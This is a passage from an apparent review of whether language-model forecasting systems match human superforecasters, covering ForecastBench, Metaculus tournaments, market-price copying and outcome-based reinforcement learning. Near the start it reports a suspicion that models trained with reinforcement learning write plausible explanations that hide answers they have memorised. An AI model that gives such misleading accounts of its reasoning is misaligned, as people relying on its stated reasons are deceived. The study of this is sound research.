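People who forecast the questions at the time found the older and newer sets almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ran to September 2024, scored 0.204. On later questions the two were about equally accurate.

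Readers also could not detect the leakage from the models' explanations. When the models had to reason step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their explanations did not mention later events, but the advantage remained. This advantage was larger for models with extensive reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suspect that this training teaches models to build plausible arguments for answers they have memorised, though the experiment did not test this directly.

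Testing only on events after the cutoff is better but not foolproof. Paleka and colleagues describe three further problems:

- **Search results.** Web pages change without changing their dates, and search engines rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.
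- **The choice of questions.** Suppose a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a question first posed in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can only know the answer already if it is no.
- **Questions written from the news.** One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

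Forecasts of events that have not yet happened avoid these problems, at the cost of a long wait for results.

### Unfair contests and lucky winners

A comparison with people also depends on which people took part and what they knew. Physicians who answer a written case without examining the patient have less information than they would in practice, and a few unpaid volunteers may not represent the best forecasters. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, as Dominus notes, while the models compared with them have kept improving.

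People can also have a timing advantage, because a market's closing price reflects news that may not have been available to the model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore also compares each model with the market price at that model's training cutoff. If nobody had placed a bet by then, the researchers used the market's opening probability, which is 50% by default. Beating that opening probability is weak evidence that a model forecasts better than people.

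When many models enter the same contest, some will appear to win by luck. Suppose 500 forecasters are exactly as good as the market, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing a statistical test for beating it. On average, twelve or thirteen will pass. Dominus corrected for this across 527 ForecastBench entries and found that none demonstrably beat the market price.

This correction does not remove luck that affects many questions at once. In September 2024, a forecaster could have treated one candidate's victory in the US presidential election as certain and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. The odds were roughly even, so this strategy would have failed badly about half the time, but it had a better chance of coming first than giving honest probabilities did. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event can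 decide the ranking.

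## Do language models forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

By the second half of 2026, the best forecasting systems built on language models were about as accurate as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A year earlier, they were clearly worse. The evidence comes mainly from two projects, ForecastBench and a series of Metaculus tournaments. Parity with human forecasters means something different in each project.

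These forecasting systems search the news and combine several forecasts, and some also check their answers against a market price, so their results do not measure only how well a model imitates human writing.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks the Institute releases 1,000 questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts.

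A program generates the dataset questions from templates, using public records such as counts of armed clashes, economic statistics and share prices. One template produces questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions come from Metaculus and three other platforms where people bet on or forecast events. Dataset and market questions count equally toward the overall score.

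The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Each of 39 superforecasters received 20 questions from a set of 200 and had nine days to answer them. About halfway through, they could read one another's forecasts and discuss them. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and the Institute scored their median forecast. It also surveyed 500 members of the public.

The table gives that round's Brier scores (lower is better). In the third row, the model received the crowd's forecast with each market question and a relevant figure, such as a chess player's current rating, with each dataset question.

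| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the question only | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model was far too large to be due to chance. The last row comes closest to showing what imitation could do by itself, because the model had no search results or crowd forecasts, although its developer had also trained it as a chat assistant. It still did better than the public on dataset questions, where knowing how often something usually happens helps a lot, but much worse on market questions. Giving the models recent news articles did not help them.

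Some market questions had not resolved when Karger and colleagues calculated these scores, so they used the crowd's latest forecast as the answer key for those questions. This probably helped forecasters who stayed close to the crowd.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

The Institute still uses the 2024 forecasts as its human baseline, although the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions. It compares the two by adjusting each score for question difficulty.

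As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the old questions, where a group of reference models averaged 0.15. A new system scores 0.14 on harder questions, where the same reference models average 0.19. Both beat the reference models by 0.05, so the adjustment ranks them equally.

The adjustment works only if the reference models are equally good at forecasting both sets of questions. A model trained in 2024 has no information about 2026 unless it can search, so it may do badly on recent questions that are not especially hard. The adjustment would then overstate the new system's skill unless the Institute's statisticians allowed for this.

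The adjustment also changes the published scores of people who have made no new forecasts. The superforecasters scored 0.096 in the original study, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives their score in October 2025 as 0.081. In March 2026 the Institute moved to a scale from 0 to 100 called the Brier Index, but the problem remained. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because its reference point had moved. Therefore, only the gap between people and models on the same leaderboard is informative.

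The best language model trailed the superforecasters by 0.026 Brier points in 2024 and by 0.020 in October 2025. By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They estimated that models were improving by about 0.017 points a year and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

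In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

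A high p-value means the test found no clear difference. It does not prove that the forecasters are equal, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The p-value of 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry is weaker support for parity than Cassi's 0.41, though both are above the usual 0.05 threshold for a statistically significant difference.

Systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July, entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. The Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill, because they more often concern one-off events and give less advantage to a machine that can look up a lot of data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in March the superforecasters led the nearest system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. In July, Cassi's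 system became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

The Institute cautioned that its comparison with the 2024 round grows less reliable over time, that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the results fit parity better than a lead for the models. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until those results are available, parity on ForecastBench means that the best of many systems did about as well as a small group's median forecast from 2024, after an adjustment for different questions.

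### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, disputes the claim. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but anyone can check most of its arguments against the benchmark's design.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the human baseline has not been updated since July 2024. The Institute concedes this, and it is the most serious problem with the result. Superforecasters in 2026 may be better than those in the baseline, not least because they can use language models.

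Superforecasters also normally revise their forecasts as news arrives, which the 2024 round hardly allowed. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives one sign of how well they forecast under their usual conditions. On the day before the election, their forecasts for 16 races had a better average Brier score than those of the prediction market Polymarket, 0.086 against 0.101. (Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters stayed ahead whoever won there.) However, this compares them with a market rather than a language model, and Senate results on a single night tend to move together, so these 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent races would.

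Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test that compared superforecasters, the market and an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system roughly matched the market, and the superforecasters beat it. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the system dipped below 90%. The US central bank did cut rates, but it makes only about eight such decisions a year, and one wrong forecast made with that much confidence would have badly hurt the superforecasters' score.

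The second objection is that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although teams are more accurate than individuals. This overstates their isolation, because they spent about half of the nine days in a group stage. Still, a professional team would have more time for discussion. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. This complaint applies less to the leading systems of 2026, which combine several forecasts of their own.

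Third, Good Judgment doubts that the questions require much judgment. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can base much of either forecast on sports or climate data. Good Judgment's clients ask about emerging risks and unfamiliar political situations, where there may be little data. Good Judgment also objects that the systems may just be copying market prices.

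Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey by the Institute in which superforecasters had raised similar doubts. One pointed out that with enough entries, a system would eventually pass the human score by chance. Several companies have now come close to that score, so a single lucky entry is an unlikely explanation. But all of them are compared with the same human baseline, so an error in the adjustment could help them all.

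The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI systems to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Systems reached parity, which is easier than a clear win, sooner than most people would have expected from those forecasts.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus has professional forecasters and bots, which are automated forecasting systems entered by developers, answer the same questions in the same season. The comparison therefore needs neither a frozen baseline nor a difficulty adjustment.

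In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then picked a team of the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on those 99. It combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

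The head-to-head score compares the two combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × (ln b − ln h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 70%, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.70 − ln 0.80), or about −13. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the professionals did better.

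The third column of the table converts each season's average into the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer if the professionals had assigned it 80% every time.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when professionals say 80% | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% | Yes |
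| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 65% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for four seasons, then nearly caught up. Metaculus did not compare the two groups in the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the improvement was sudden or gradual. Metaculus (2026) had expected AI systems to keep improving, and in February it projected that they could overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027.

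The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, with almost the same number of questions, it ran from −28.63 to −11.41. The interval is narrower because the gap between the two teams' scores varied less from one question to the next. Better bots could explain this, but so could questions with fairly obvious answers, which leave the teams less room to disagree.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference and finds no significant change since spring. That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6 for the difference, so the bots' true level could be anywhere from about 75% to 85% on the table's scale. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is a less precise estimate of the gap.

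The best individual professionals still did better than every individual bot. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The professionals also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Parity on Metaculus therefore means that ten good bots together matched ten professionals together on short-range questions.

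Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals, but only in small teams. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots probably share errors that averaging can't remove.

When Good Judgment published its objections in July 2026, it could still cite Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin". The spring and summer results have made that claim out of date. They also weaken the argument that models match human forecasters on ForecastBench only because its baseline is old, since a test with new human forecasts also suggests parity.

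### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in the summer season, among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one cruise ship's passengers.

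The Cup win received a lot of attention, but it is weaker evidence than the paired test. Metaculus opens the Cup to both new and experienced forecasters, so the entrants are not necessarily the best. Entrants also choose how much effort to put in. They earn the most points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible, so it helps to forecast early and update often. A bot can revisit every question every day, while a volunteer competing for a share of $5,000 may not have the time.

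A bot's percentile in the Cup can depend heavily on how many questions the other entrants forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an earlier season, spring 2026, a simple Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast most of the questions, which is below the middle.

The summer result is still a large advance on that, and it has helped to change some forecasters' minds. In August 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that they are now close, though by then he was working with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems. The Cup shows that a few systems can outscore a large field of volunteers, but not that they can match a team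 of selected professionals.

### What the scaffold does, and how much it adds

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that a forecasting scaffold makes a model slower and more expensive to use, because the model does more work. Cassi's system is a good example, because the company told the Institute how it works. The January 2026 version went through five steps:

1. A model splits the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
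2. The program retrieves web pages and discards those that are out of date or off the subject.
3. Several models read what is left and make forecasts. In January these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a forecasting platform and the answer is far from the market price, a model reviews the answer and may change it.

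The July version kept this structure but had better searching and more sources of data. Bastani and colleagues found that the fifth step, looking at what other people thought, improved the January system's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. That was more than half of the 0.017-point gap between the leading systems and the superforecasters at the time.

The benefit of the other steps is less clear. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 some search tools and a programming tool, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them. This method was much simpler than Cassi's but tied with it in January. The tie shows that an elaborate scaffold was not essential, though Cassi's extra steps may still have helped, because the two companies used different models.

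Metaculus comes closer to holding the scaffold constant. It runs dozens of models with the same basic prompt and gives most of them news summaries. The prompt tells the model to consider how much time remains, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is standard advice among human forecasters, and it may have been in the model's training text, but the model might not apply it unprompted.

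One of these simple bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026, only one made the top twenty, and none made the top ten. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the choice of scaffold matters much more when everyone uses frontier models. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, runs several kinds of search at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the results of repeated runs. Metaculus reports this description from the developer but doesn't claim that it explains the win.

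Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems. ForecastBench's best scores had been improving by about 0.015 Brier points a year, so a six-month lag corresponds to about 0.0075 points. This rough comparison suggests that most of the progress since 2024 came from better models and the rest from scaffolds.

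Developers are still looking for better designs. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* claims a record ForecastBench score for a system that keeps a written summary of its beliefs, with a probability attached, and revises it after each search. A good scaffold can also be built with little time or money. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the summer Cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

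Scaffolds also allow a kind of feedback that human forecasters cannot get. A developer can give a system only the information that was available before a past event, see how well it forecasts, change the instructions and try again. The model starts afresh each time, while a person would remember the answer. The exercise suffers from leakage, however, if the model's training data contains the answer. Some companies also train the model itself on past outcomes. Even without retraining the model, a developer can keep the prompts and search methods that would have worked and drop the rest, so the finished system partly reflects events themselves as well as what people wrote about them.

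## Do their forecasts add to what the crowd already says, and does the skill carry to harder questions?

A forecasting system can score well by using other people's opinions. Language models without search add almost nothing to a market price. The best complete systems, which also do research, probably add something, but the evidence is limited. Researchers know even less about how well these systems answer harder questions, such as what a policy change would cause or what will happen in ten years.

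### What copying would earn

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5, then the highest-scoring language model, had largely repeated those prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. The Institute noted that a model could do even better by looking up the current price.

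In August 2026 Dominus calculated ForecastBench's copier baseline, calling it the copier line. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score on the due date from the entrant's and averages the differences. It then adds the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 at the time, and converts the result B to an index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

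Someone who submitted the due-date price would have a difference of zero and an index of 72.3. But entrants see an older price, whose Brier score is 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives an index of only 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
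| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code and data are public, and the arithmetic is correct. For example, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to the published 75.6.

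None of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market after the correction for multiple tests, and 442 did significantly worse. The test used the market price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price entrants were shown, but Dominus describes the result as losing to the price they were shown. Against that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than an entry that just copied it, though this count makes no allowance for luck.

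Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the correction is too harsh on these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for ranking so high on the same leaderboard. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still look better than the market by luck.

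The benchmark's own models, which had no search tools, answered the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they did little better than someone who always says 50%. With it, they did much better, but their forecasts were still worse on average than the price itself. The Institute estimated in 2025 that the best scores without the price were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice as fast as the best scores with it.

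A forecast close to the market price may still be independent. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where well-informed forecasters will nearly agree. Outside teams also don't publish what they show their models. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

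### Information the price does not contain

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tested whether about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds contained information that the market lacked. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price, then measured how much the fit improved when they added a language model's forecasts.

The improvement is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The superforecasters added roughly 0.09 nats, which is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 70% to about 77%. The language models added 0.001 nats, which is like going from 70% to 70.07%. The models of 2026 added no more than those of 2024.

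The superforecasters' figure and their score in the table above both come from a single round in July 2024, so the two analyses share one small sample of human forecasts. The models' figure covers the models that the benchmark runs itself, with basic prompts. Systems from outside teams, which can search and use other tools, added somewhat more, but the paper calls this signal fragile.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that does its own research. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market. Combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the price did not reflect.

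Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports a clearer win for the system that keeps a running written summary of its beliefs. Murphy tested it on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline repeats the market price on market questions and, on dataset questions, gives how often similar questions have resolved yes. The system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index and the baseline scored 69.9. None of the three rival systems had a statistically clear lead over the baseline.

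Most of the evidence for this win comes from the dataset questions, where the system led by 4.5 points. On market questions it led by 2.3 points, but that could easily be chance. It was 5.1 points ahead on one batch of 100 questions and 0.1 behind on the other. The system clearly beats a historical frequency, but Murphy's test does not show that it improves on the crowd. A test on past questions also risks leakage, although an audit found later information in only 1.5% of the search results the system kept.

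### Interest rates and the pull of the market

A system that can search will often find the crowd's opinion even if nobody supplies it. The AI system that lost to the superforecasters in the *Financial Times* test on US interest rates did this. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". It had also started from market odds before the September 2025 meeting. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

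The superforecasters also had an advantage on these decisions in earlier periods. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a *Financial Times* finding that they were on average 30% more accurate in 2024–2025 than futures, contracts whose prices reflect what traders expect the central bank to do. Good Judgment also reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards no further rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

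Good Judgment argues that a system tied to market prices can't avoid this kind of overreaction, because its forecasts move with the market. That is a fair criticism of the system tested, but a developer could build one that ignores prices until it has made its own forecast. The test also covered little more than a dozen decisions, and Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest, chose the example from 2023.

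### Evidence of independent skill

The Metaculus tournaments give better evidence that AI systems can forecast for themselves. The bots came close to the professionals in 2026 without seeing their forecasts, so they can't have copied them. Metaculus also opened each question to the bots for only an hour and a half, but a bot's web search could still have found a market's odds on the same or a similar event. More than a third of the questions both groups answered in spring asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol in April, or a choice among several options, so the result does not rest on yes-or-no questions alone.

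Trading is in principle a stricter test, because a trader can't profit by agreeing with the price. Hindustan Times reports two successes on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Preseen co-founder Theo Summer and quotes his partner as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy.

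These claims come from companies with forecasts to sell, and neither article gives a full trading record. FutureSearch gained about $6,000 in roughly three months, which luck could easily produce. Summer's return is harder to attribute to luck. In a fair market, a trader's chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000 is at most 1 in 55,000. Prediction markets have millions of users, so a few might manage it by luck if enough of them kept staking everything they had, but it would be quite a coincidence if one of those few also ran a forecasting company. Summer may well have had an advantage, but it could have come from reacting to news faster than other traders or from his own choice of bets.

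### Research in place of judgment

Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, suggests in his newsletter, Telling the Future, how AI systems could forecast well without good judgment. He accepts that models generally have worse judgment than people because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed. In his view, people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long.

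An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and on how often similar things have happened. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

This argument fits several of the results above. Models without search add almost nothing to a market price, while systems that do research seem to add more, and Murphy's system had its clearest lead on questions with plenty of data. If de Neufville is right, much of the recent progress came from searching and calculating, and less from judgment the models absorbed from human writing. But a model still has to identify relevant precedents, and it probably learned to do that from text.

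The argument is weaker where there are few precedents or nobody recorded the important facts. De Neufville himself says the systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters make. He also thinks a single probability is of limited use to decision-makers, because they need to know what would make the event more or less likely.

### If one thing happens, what follows?

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the idea of a condition. The Institute's researchers expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems are better than an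 average intelligent person, but they thought superforecasters were still ahead.

ForecastBench can't settle whether the skill carries to harder questions. Its original version asked models, but not people, for the chance that two events would both happen. Karger and colleagues calculated the human answers by treating the events as independent, which they acknowledged put people at a disadvantage. If two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, this method gives 25%, but the right answer is 50%.

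Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker, because it doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy weakens before an election. If it does, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the chance of a recession after the election is 50%. If it doesn't, those chances are 40% and 10%. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession is still 33% if the Democrats win and 17% if they lose, because a weak economy makes both a Democratic win and a recession more likely.

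Forecasting the weak and the strong economy separately removes the illusion, because in each case the chance of a recession is the same whoever wins. An AI system could do this for many background factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for a machine. Astral Codex Ten says that at least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The method would give wrong answers if it left out an important factor or held fixed something that the election changes.

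To measure causal forecasting directly, the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see the true effect of the change. World politics is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment may still show how much accuracy systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, if the loss is similar in both settings.

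### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks also work on conditional forecasts. The chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. A system that puts the chance of the Democrats winning at 60%, and the chance of a recession if they win at 50%, should put the chance of both at 30%.

If it says 40%, a gambler who trades with it at its own odds can make money whatever happens. She makes three trades:

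- She sells it a bet that pays $1 if both things happen, for 40 cents.
- She buys a bet that pays $1 if a recession follows a Democratic win, for 50 cents, with a refund if the Democrats lose.
- She pays 30 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if the Democrats win.

If the Democrats win and a recession follows, she pays out $1 and receives $1.50. If they win without a recession, she receives 50 cents, and if they lose, she gets her 50-cent refund. In every case she ends up 10 cents ahead.

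Researchers have automated checks of this kind with a program that writes questions, derives related ones, collects a model's forecasts and measures how badly they conflict. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores, so consistency can be an early sign of accuracy when outcomes are years away. But stronger models tend to be better at many things at once, so the correlation does not show that removing a model's contradictions would make it more accurate. A system that copied prices from a well-run market would also look consistent, without adding anything to the market's forecasts.

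### Progress in AI and the distant future

The usual methods of good forecasting seem to have failed at predicting the progress of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. It counts as one of these failures a forecast from early summer 2026 that gave a 5% chance that an AI would, by the end of the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

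Some experts don't find this strange. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a long list of misses may come from a single mistake. Others suspect that forecasters who start from the historical rate and adjust it slightly (Tetlock's "foxes") do worse here than those who reason from one big idea (his "hedgehogs"), such as the steady gains from training larger models. If so, a model that has learned the foxes' approach from human writing will repeat their mistake, and a prompt that stresses the status quo, like the one Metaculus gives its own bots, could make it worse.

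Asking a system to adopt the opposing view does not solve this. The Institute's researchers said that a system told to forecast as if it agreed with people who expect very fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what that view implies. It seems to imitate the group's conclusion without following its reasoning.

AI systems remain almost untested on forecasts over several years. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the dataset questions in Murphy's study looked at most 90 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an advantage over longer periods, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten identifies one good study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only people. Testing a model on past decades would avoid the wait,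 but its training data would have to exclude what happened next, because telling the model to ignore that information does not work.

A public record of longer-range forecasts has begun to accumulate. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published AI forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Readers can sort the forecasts by time horizon. The experts forecast only six main events, and the forecasts were not all made on the same date, so later forecasters may have had news that earlier ones lacked.

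## What does training on real outcomes add to imitation?

Training on outcomes makes language models better forecasters, at least of news events that resolve within weeks. Much of the gain comes from more realistic probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence. But most of the measurements are tests on past questions, and several come from companies that sell the trained models.

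To test what training on outcomes adds, researchers take a model trained on text, train it further on how events turned out, and give both versions the same new questions.

### From a past event to a reward

The training repeats five steps:

1. A developer picks a question whose answer became known only after the model's training text ends, such as whether regulators would approve a merger by March 2025.
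2. A program supplies news from before a chosen date and withholds everything later.
3. The model reasons in writing and states a probability, usually several times from the same news.
4. A scoring rule compares each probability with the outcome and turns it into a reward.
5. The program adjusts the model so that the reasoning behind the better-scoring answers becomes more likely.

The reward is often the negative Brier score, so smaller errors get a higher reward. Suppose the model answers a question four times, giving the probabilities in the first column below. The program subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward, then reinforces answers with a positive result and discourages those with a negative one. The last column gives the average result over many similar questions, 70% of which turn out yes.

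| Answer | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Average when 70% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | 0.295 | −0.055 |
| 60% | −0.005 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 70% | 0.065 | −0.035 | 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If it happens, answering 90% scores better than answering 70%, so a single question can teach the model to be overconfident. Over many such questions, answering 70% scores best, so the model can learn to give that answer without being told the true probability.

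A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't have this property, because it is the same whether the model was 60% or 99% sure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will produce overconfident models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, and their model's probabilities scored worse than if it had put no confidence in any of its answers.

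The last step of the standard training method can undermine even a good scoring rule, because it also divides the four results by their spread. In the example, the spread is wider when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake, and 90% becomes the best answer on average. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it. But without the division, the model sometimes drifted into a mixture of English and Chinese, so they added penalties for gibberish.

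### How much the forecasts improve

In an early attempt in 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues combined outcomes with imitation. They had a model write several forecasts with reasons, then trained it to imitate the ones that scored better than the crowd. Because each event happens only once, this selection can keep lucky forecasts as well as sound ones.

Turtel and colleagues used outcomes directly as the reward. Their 14-billion-parameter starting model had been trained only to imitate text, first ordinary writing and then the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so their experiment is the cleanest test of what outcomes add to imitation. They trained the model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, then on 100,000 more generated by a program, and tested it on later questions.

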